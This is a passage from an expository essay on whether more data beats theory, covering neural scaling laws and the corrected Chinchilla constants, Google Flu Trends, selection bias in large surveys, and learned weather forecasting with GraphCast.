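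Steady gains in points can't go on forever, because accuracy stops at 100%. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found a more durable pattern in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor:

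error = constant × (number of examples)^(−*b*)

Existing theory mostly predicted an exponent *b* of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, so reducing error took much more data than predicted. Halving the error takes four times the data with an exponent of 0.5, and about 225 times with 0.128, the figure for translation. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

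Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the size of the model as well as the amount of text. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their largest training set had 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in either quantity as long as the other was plentiful. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a network with 6 wide layers was within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters.

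Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, which is nearly the reverse of the 2009 essay's claim.

That advice was wrong about data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule that normally makes adjustments to the parameters progressively smaller as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs on little text look worse than they are. Many of their models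 were also very small.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla using the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

### Working the formula

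Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one equation:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, the model's average surprisal per token, measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms used for bits. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from having finite text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of past training runs.

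Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked them by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published graph. The constants fitted the reconstructed data badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded *b*, which matters when *D* is in the trillions, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The replication gave *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658.

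With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss works out as:

1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

The same calculation for Gopher, and for a model of Chinchilla's size with twice the text, gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
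| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with twice the text | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.081 | 0.058 | 1.957 |

Doubling the data by adding another 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.017, less than 1%, and reduce perplexity from 7.20 to 7.08. Unlimited text would bring the loss down only to 1.899, because the penalty for the model's finite size would remain. Under the original constants, the same doubling would lower the loss by 0.029.

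The formula also explains why Gopher did worse. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must trade parameters against text. Making a model 1% larger shrinks its size penalty by about *a*%, and adding 1% more text shrinks the text penalty by about *b*%. The split is best when these two gains are equal. For Chinchilla they nearly are (0.3478 × 0.0815 = 0.028 and 0.3658 × 0.0752 = 0.028). For Gopher, adding 1% more text would have helped almost three times as much as adding 1% more parameters.

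*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the same equation how the best ratio of text to parameters changes with the budget *C*:

*D*/*N* ∝ *C*^((*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*))

Because *a* and *b* are almost equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. The uncorrected constants implied about 70, which was inconsistent with how Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla. The rule accounts only for the compute used in training. A company that expects heavy use of its model has reason to train a smaller one on more text, since each answer then takes less compute.

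Neither the constants nor the ratio is universal. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the equation to diffusion models, which produce text by a different method, and recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than the Chinchilla rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model because its slope can differ between ranges.

Predicting larger runs is a harder test of the equation than fitting existing ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the equation fit all of Hoffmann's runs well. But when they fitted it only to runs that used less computing power and then predicted runs that used up to 50 times as much as the largest of those, the predictions were noticeably worse. Their own, more complicated formula did better over gaps of up to 1,000 times, though only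 on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. The comparison is fair, and it also shows that the laws don't describe what a model learns. An engineer can use the Chinchilla formula to budget a training run without learning anything about grammar or about what the model will do with its parameters.

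The formula also doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.001 to 1. The model has gone from being unable to do arithmetic to doing it perfectly. The surprisal of those tokens falls by 6.9 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0007, far less than it would from doubling Chinchilla's training text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide such changes, much as figures for economic growth don't show which inventions caused it.

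An average also hides differences between kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla on 16 text collections with Jurassic-1, which had more than twice as many parameters but about a fifth as much training text. Chinchilla predicted 14 of the collections better, while Jurassic-1 did better on the other two, a set of mathematics problems and a chat archive about the Ubuntu operating system.

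The researchers did not give their models rules of English grammar, but their choice of training text relied a good deal on human judgment about what is worth reading. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages linked in Reddit posts with roughly three or more upvotes, so thousands of Reddit users helped select the text. Hoffmann and colleagues set by hand how much of the text came from books, news, code and Wikipedia.

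### The Bitter Lesson

People often cite scaling laws together with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and repeatedly saw researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and a simpler method that used far more computing power eventually overtook their approach.

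Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", like "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), tells researchers to stop hand-coding their knowledge into systems. But Sutton gives the credit to computation. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computing keeps getting cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning, and only learning needs data.

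Sutton's first example barely involves data. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of possible moves, and Sutton notes that learning played no big role. Go programs did learn, but largely from games against themselves, so they used computing power to generate most of their data. Only his examples from speech and vision fit the 2009 essay well. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and networks trained on huge collections of recordings later beat the statistical methods.

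The modern networks in Sutton's vision example still use some domain theory, though he mentions it only in passing. He says they have discarded the old theories of edges and shapes and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture. This is domain theory because it assumes that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right.

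Experiments can measure how much that assumption helps. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters got 86% of the test pictures right. A plain network with 1.7 million parameters and no convolution got 52%. Both got every training picture right, so the 34-point difference came from the design, not the data. With much more data, the advantage may shrink. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) cites a finding that transformers, which aren't built to treat all positions alike, can end up doing so more consistently than convolutional networks.

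### Why large networks generalize at all

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to answer a different question, whether neural networks can fit random noise. Their convolutional network had about 33 parameters for each of its 50,000 training pictures, enough to memorize them all. According to classical learning theory, which Vapnik helped to build, if a class of models is too inflexible to fit random noise, then a model from that class that fits the training data has probably found a real pattern. Many researchers assumed that neural networks were inflexible enough in practice, despite their parameter counts.

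Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with one drawn at random. A picture of a frog might now be labeled a truck, so a picture's content no longer helped predict its label. The same network, with the same settings, fitted the random labels perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. It classified 9.8% of test pictures correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. The networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels. ImageNet has more than a million pictures, and a network memorized random labels for 95% of them.

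So the networks are flexible enough to fit noise, and the classical guarantee is useless for them. The usual precautions against memorizing couldn't explain the good results either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and stopped training on altered copies of the pictures, accuracy with true labels fell only from 89% to 86%.

Most explanations since then rely on an inductive bias toward solutions that also work on new data. Wilson argues that older theory already covers this. One theorem he uses applies to any model that can be stored in a short file. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for a measure of error between 0 and 1,

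error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *K* is roughly the length of the file in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. Take a yes-or-no task with a million examples, and a model that is wrong on 5% of them and compresses to 10,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error on new data is at most about 11%. A model that has memorized a million random labels needs about a million bits to store them. The bound then comes to 59%, which is worse than guessing and so promises nothing. The theorem therefore separates the two halves of the random-labels experiment, and researchers have used relatives of it to get meaningful guarantees for language models.

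Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find appeals to simplicity unsatisfactory in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts concern the simplicity of the single model that training finds. How simple one model is depends on the language used to describe it, since a pattern with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. They know of no general theorem linking this kind of simplicity to success on new data.

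The two positions are closer than they look. Wilson's bound is valid for any code chosen in advance, so it can certify a particular network after training. But it assumes that the network compresses well. No one has explained why training on real photographs and sentences so often produces such networks, and the answer must depend partly on the data.

### Why the curve is a power law

Even a good guarantee wouldn't predict the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Three proposed explanations have received most of the attention since.

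One explanation of the exponent starts from the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A learner might handle a new case by comparing it with the nearest example it has seen. If examples vary along a line, having ten times as many makes the gaps between neighbors ten times smaller. On a flat surface the gaps shrink by a factor of only 3.2, and in *d* dimensions by a factor of 10^(1/*d*). If error is proportional to the gap, the exponent is 1/*d*, and a small exponent means that the data vary in many ways. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) base their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, on the related idea that all successful learning exploits the low-dimensional structure of data.

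In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan tested a refined version on artificial data whose dimension they could set, and the exponents changed roughly as predicted. The idea is hard to check for language because the exponent depends on the choice of equation. By the simple rule, the exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for text implies about 11 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 implies about 3. The Chinchilla formula subtracts the unavoidable loss *E* before measuring the slope, and the earlier formula doesn't.

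Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still fails wherever it needs a rarer one. If the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.35, these failures add up to a loss proportional to 1/*n*^0.35. The model can learn each skill suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly, which would reconcile smooth scaling laws with abrupt new abilities. Michaud and colleagues saw this in networks trained on an artificial task made of many small puzzles.

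The simplest version also predicts the exponent for data. If a model must see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, the number of skills learned grows as *D*^(1/1.35), and the exponent for text should be 0.35/1.35, or 0.26. The exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.28, is close to this, but the corrected one, 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02, is well above it. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that theorists had been using the published constants, so the rounding and the early stop affected theory as well as engineering.

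The third idea is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The direct evidence for it comes from studies of individual neurons. Overlapping features interfere with one another. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling a network's width should halve the interference. Networks usually get deeper as they get wider, which makes the number of parameters grow as the cube of the width. Loss should then fall as *N*^(−1/3), which is close to the corrected size exponent of 0.348. In 2025 Yizhou Liu and colleagues reported that the loss of several families of openly available language models does fall roughly in inverse proportion to their width.

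Width can't be the whole explanation, though. The 6-layer network that Kaplan and colleagues tested was 2.7 times as wide as the 48-layer one and did no better. Superposition also explains only the extra error from limited model size, not the extra error from limited training text.

Li and Maddison describe another family of theories, in which a simple linear model learns from data that vary along many directions, each less informative than the one before. These theories reproduce the Chinchilla formula almost exactly, but they assume that the importance of the directions follows a power law, just as the theory of skills assumes power-law frequencies. They don't explain why the world's data have this form. Linguists have known since the 1930s that word frequencies approximately follow a power law, and they still debate why.

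### When more data adds less

The Chinchilla formula treats all tokens as new and equally good. Hoffmann and colleagues expected their results to hold only when a model trains on its text about once, though Chinchilla's own training included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but after many more passes, further training added almost nothing.

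Variety matters as well as quantity. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) replaced Google's collection of 300 million pictures with one of nearly 3 billion. The larger collection gave a better model even within the first 300 million pictures of training, before any picture had been repeated in either case. More data can also mislead when the sample is biased, as happened with Google Flu Trends.

Choosing which examples to train on can change how quickly error falls as data grows. Error falls slowly under a power law partly because most new examples resemble old ones. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in theory, a good enough way of ranking examples by difficulty lets error fall faster than any power law as the selected dataset grows. They also found faster-than-usual improvement in image networks. Keeping the hard examples worked best when the initial dataset was large, and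 keeping the easy ones worked best when it was small. Ranking the examples is the difficult part, because it requires knowing which ones are informative before training on them.

Data selection matters more as text runs short. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Epoch AI, the research group behind the corrected constants, estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. It expected developers to use up that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The limited supply constrains how far developers can follow the 2009 essay's advice to use data that already exists in the wild.

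Developers can use models to generate more training text. But models produce common phrases too often and rare ones too seldom, so a new model trained only on their output loses the rare cases that Halevy and colleagues thought most worth keeping. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the text degrades badly after several generations of such training. Other experiments found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

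Reinforcement learning offers another way, as Sutton's Go example suggests. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that improved greatly at mathematics and programming this way. After its ordinary training on text, it received no further worked solutions from people. The new information comes from the checker, which has the correct answer or can run the code. In Go, it comes from the rules of the game. No such program exists for judging a poem or a diagnosis, so developers still have to pay people to evaluate the answers.

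## Google Flu Trends and large surveys: when more data misleads

The power-law gains in the last section came from testing models on data similar to their training data. When the data differ from what people want to know about, adding more may not help, and a large dataset can make a wrong answer look certain. The best-known example came from Google in the same year as the essay by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira.

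### Fifty million searches and four winters

Each week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms, but it publishes the figures one to two weeks late. Google built Google Flu Trends to estimate these figures within about a day from people's searches. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked.

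They counted how often Americans typed each of the 50 million most common queries, week by week, between 2003 and 2008. The model itself was tiny. *Q* is the share of a region's searches that are related to flu, and *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(*Q*/(1 − *Q*))

The hard part was deciding which searches to count in *Q*. Ginsberg and colleagues tested each of the 50 million queries separately in nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. They ranked the queries by how well these models predicted weeks left out of the fitting, then added up the best ones and found that accuracy peaked with the top 45. They described this selection as "requiring no prior knowledge about influenza". Finally, they fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 official data points, 128 weeks for each region.

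The first results were very good. The model's estimates for 42 later weeks, which were not used to build it, had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. All 45 of its queries were about flu, its remedies, its complications or related illnesses. But 19 of the next 55 queries, including searches about high school basketball, had nothing to do with flu. Accuracy dropped steeply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added.

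Basketball ranked high because its season, like that of flu, runs through the winter. Such shared seasonality was a bigger danger than random noise. If the weeks were independent and the search counts pure noise, the best of 50 million queries would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with one region's 128 weeks, and matching nine regions at once would be much harder. But the weeks were not independent, because flu rises and falls about once a winter. Many other things do too, and the training data covered only four winters. The CDC also supplied no figures outside the flu season, so the model was never fitted to a summer week.

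### What went wrong

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1, began spreading outside the usual flu season. Google Flu Trends missed it entirely, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Google revised the model that year, but by February 2013 it was estimating more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC.

David Lazer and colleagues examined the revised model in 2014 and found that the overestimates had started much earlier. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple forecast from older CDC figures and the time of year would have done better, with an average error of 0.311 against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted the current week better. One week's error also helped to predict the next, a pattern that ordinary statistical methods could have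 corrected for.

Lazer and colleagues offered two explanations. One was that Google had searched 50 million queries for a match to 1,152 data points, and so was likely to pick up queries that just happened to follow the flu. In their view the original model detected partly flu and partly winter, which would explain why it missed an outbreak that came in spring. They said the developers had ignored the warning in the basketball queries and weeded such queries out by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues instead describe an automatic cutoff. It worked on the available data, but those data couldn't show what would happen in an unusual year.

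The other explanation was that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cough might now search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. This is a form of distribution shift, caused by the company that ran the model. But the evidence is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, but Google never published the 45 queries the model used, so outsiders couldn't check which of them had caused the errors.

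Many people blamed Google Flu Trends' errors on alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that worried healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates. Such searches probably contributed to the errors in the worst weeks, but they can't explain the errors that had begun more than a year before that winter.

The model failed even though Google's engineers understood it almost completely. They could read all 45 queries and write the formula on one line, but they had no reason to expect that people would keep searching in the same way.

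### Adding searches to the official figures

Search data can still be useful alongside the CDC's reports. Lazer and colleagues found that combining the two brought the average error down to 0.232, less than half that of Google Flu Trends alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model that combines 100 search queries with past CDC figures, including those from the same time in earlier years. Every week, ARGO refits to the previous two years of data and drops queries that no longer help, keeping 14 on average.

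The table shows each forecast's root mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous week's CDC figure. A value below 1 means the forecast had a smaller error than the naive one.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 H1N1 outbreak | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Last three weeks of CDC figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
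| Both of the above | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Google Flu Trends looks accurate for 2009, perhaps partly because Google used data from that outbreak to fit the revised model. Simply adding its estimates to the CDC figures improved accuracy little overall and reduced it in 2012–13. ARGO did better because it could change the weight of each query separately. It still missed the peak of the 2012–13 season by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

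These were reconstructions after the fact. They also assumed that last week's CDC figure was available, although the reports took one to three weeks to appear. Still, the gap between ARGO and the forecasts that used only CDC figures is large enough to suggest that searches contain information about flu. ARGO extracts it with modest domain theory, namely that flu is seasonal, this week resembles last week, and search habits change. Google discontinued Flu Trends in 2015.

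### How two million answers can be worth 400

Google Flu Trends had to infer illness from searches. A survey can ask people directly, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out exactly how much error this selection bias causes in an average.

Take a population of *N* people and let *G* be the outcome of interest, such as 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else. Let *R* be 1 for the *n* people in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The average of *R* over the population is then the fraction recorded, *f* = *n*/*N*. Multiplying *G* by *R* removes everyone who wasn't recorded, so the average in the dataset is the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. The error is the difference between this and the true average:

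error = average(*R* × *G*)/*f* − average(*G*)
= [average(*R* × *G*) − average(*R*) × average(*G*)]/*f*

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of *G* gives

error = ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*))/*f* × σ = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

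Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the dataset is correlated with the outcome. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing from the dataset, and σ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person.

Suppose five people in a village of ten are vaccinated, and three vaccinated people and one unvaccinated person answer a survey. The survey estimate is 75%, but the true rate is 50%. ρ is 0.408, the square root is √(6/4) = 1.225 and σ is 0.5, so their product is 0.25, which equals the error. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the four people came to answer.

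Meng applied it to the US presidential election of 2016. By his rough guess, all the polls of the last weeks together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey he estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. The minus sign means that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to answer. In an evenly split electorate, that is what happens if 0.95% of his supporters take part and 1.05% of everyone else. The size of the error is then

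0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of that size gives a margin of error below 0.07 points.

To express this as an effective sample size, ask how many people chosen at random would give an equally large typical error. For *m* people the average squared error is about σ²/*m*. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for *m* gives

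*m* = *f*/((1 − *f*) × ρ²) = 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025) = 404

The 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as 404 answers from a random sample would. Polling twice as many people in the same way, so that 1.9% of one group and 2.1% of the other take part, would leave the error at 2.5 points. Meng wrote, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because only the stated margin of error would shrink.

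Random sampling avoids this because it makes ρ extremely small. For a population the size of the US electorate, ρ is typically around 0.00005 in a random sample, about a hundredth of the value in the example. Pollsters can also give more weight to groups that answer too rarely, but this removes all the bias only if they know how likely each person was to answer. They can't learn ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1, so they need the true average from another source, such as an election result.

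### The vaccination surveys of 2021

The CDC counted doses during the first months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, which made it possible to check survey estimates of uptake. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

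| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count was uncertain, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was at least 14 percentage points too high, although its margin of error was only about a quarter of a point. In April the survey's effective sample size was below 10. By contrast, the 95% intervals of the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

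The difference lay mostly in how the surveys recruited people. Facebook showed an invitation at the top of the news feed to a random selection of adults who had used the site in the past month, as *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023) describes. But the people who chose to answer weren't a random subset of those invited, and people who don't use Facebook couldn't take part. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

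Weighting explains only part of the error. The Facebook survey was weighted by age, gender and state but not by education. Even after weighting, its share of people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, was nearly 20 points too low. But the Census survey was weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still far too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time. They suspect that political views and rural residence account for some of the remaining error. Neither large survey asked about party preference or was weighted by where people lived within a state.

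A small sample doesn't guarantee quality. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The typical error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys were off by more than chance could explain. Most were too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low, so researchers can't assume they know the direction of a bias.

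The people who ran the Facebook survey objected that it was never meant to measure the national vaccination rate. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) explains that they needed many answers every day to spot local outbreaks early, and that a constant bias does no harm when the goal is to detect change. The paper also tests how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. Matching the accuracy of its ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March, when the states' rates were still close together, and 15,000 to 20,000 in summer. The ranking became much more accurate during April and May, while ρ for the national average got worse.

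This is a good reply about rankings, and Bradley and colleagues' own figures for May support it, but it is weaker on change over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani report that the survey tracked each state's vaccination rate closely, but they measured this with a rank correlation, which depends only on whether two series rise and fall together. The number of people who have had a first dose can't fall, so almost any steadily rising series would correlate well with it. The survey's national error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey greatly overstated how fast vaccination was proceeding.

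*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case in India, where the same Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week. It overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, which made it as accurate as a random sample of two people. Only 40% of Indian adults used Facebook actively, and 74% of the weighted respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of adults. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points, which made it as accurate as a random sample of nine. In both India and the United States, the Facebook survey had a larger effective sample size for weekly changes in the vaccination rate than for the rate itself, which gives Reinhart and Tibshirani some support.

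### When the data are not the thing to be predicted

These failures don't refute what Halevy and colleagues argued in their 2009 essay, which was mainly about language. In language tasks, the text people produce is also what the program has to handle. A translation program trained on translators' work will handle similar sentences, and it doesn't have to describe sentences that people chose not to write. A survey has to describe everyone, including people who didn't answer, and Google Flu Trends had to estimate illness from searches alone. More data reduces random error in all of these tasks, but most of the error in the surveys and Google Flu Trends wasn't random.

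Norvig himself soon qualified the essay's advice. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) summarizes a 2010 lecture in which he described a "data threshold" beyond which more data brings no improvement. Sometimes performance even gets worse, which he thought might be due to the quality of the added data.

Size can make up for bias if a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80%. The records estimate the population average more accurately as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only 50%, the limit falls to about 13 times, which makes it much harder to choose between them and the survey.

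Judging how large ρ is likely to be still requires knowing how the records were made. US unemployment insurance records, for example, cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. An analyst who has only the file may never notice that federal workers are missing, and so may not look for data on them elsewhere. Knowing about such gaps is a kind of theory, about record-keeping rather than wages or disease. Analysts of hospital records need it too, because those records describe patients whom doctors have already treated.

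## Weather forecasts learned from past weather

Weather records have gaps too, especially over the oceans, but meteorologists can fill them using the equations that govern the atmosphere. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira recommended relying on data in subjects that have no such equations, so weather is a harder test of their advice. Forecasts based on these equations already worked and had been improving for decades when neural networks trained on past weather began to beat them around 2022.

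### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few seconds or minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values. The German model ICON takes steps of 36 seconds when its grid points are 20 km apart (Selz and Craig, 2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*), so a ten-day forecast takes 24,000 steps. Thunderstorms are smaller than the boxes, so meteorologists estimate their overall effect with simplified formulas. More computing power allows smaller boxes, but a longer record of past weather doesn't directly improve the equations.

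A learned model gets its rule for the next step from that record. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind network that works with snapshots of the whole atmosphere. Each snapshot has 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe, including the temperature and wind at 37 levels.

The network takes in the current snapshot and the one from six hours earlier. Its first layer transfers them to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points. In each of the next 16 layers, every mesh point updates its numbers using those of the points linked to it. Some links are short and others span thousands of kilometers, so information can cross the globe in a few layers. The last layer converts the result into a change for every number on the original grid:

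next snapshot = current snapshot + network(current snapshot, previous snapshot)

Suppose the temperature at one point was 12.0 degrees at midnight and is 15.0 at 6 a.m. If the network outputs a change of +2.4 for that point, the forecast for noon is 17.4. The program then feeds 15.0 and 17.4 back in, along with all the other numbers, to get the forecast for 6 p.m. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast and take less than a minute.

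Training adjusted GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters to reduce its squared error in predicting the weather from 1979 to 2017. The loss covered one six-hour step at first and 12 consecutive steps by the end. Nobody gave the network an equation for the wind, though meteorology guided the choice of variables.

GraphCast was more accurate on 2018 weather than the best physical forecast of the time for 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. Part of that advantage could have come from blurring, which means predicting something close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the wind will be either 10 or 14 meters per second, with equal chances. A forecast of 12 always has a squared error of 4, while a forecast of 10 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Training on squared error therefore favors 12, even though the wind will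 not be 12. To test how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred each set of forecasts by the amount that most improved its scores. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the combinations.

### A record built with physics

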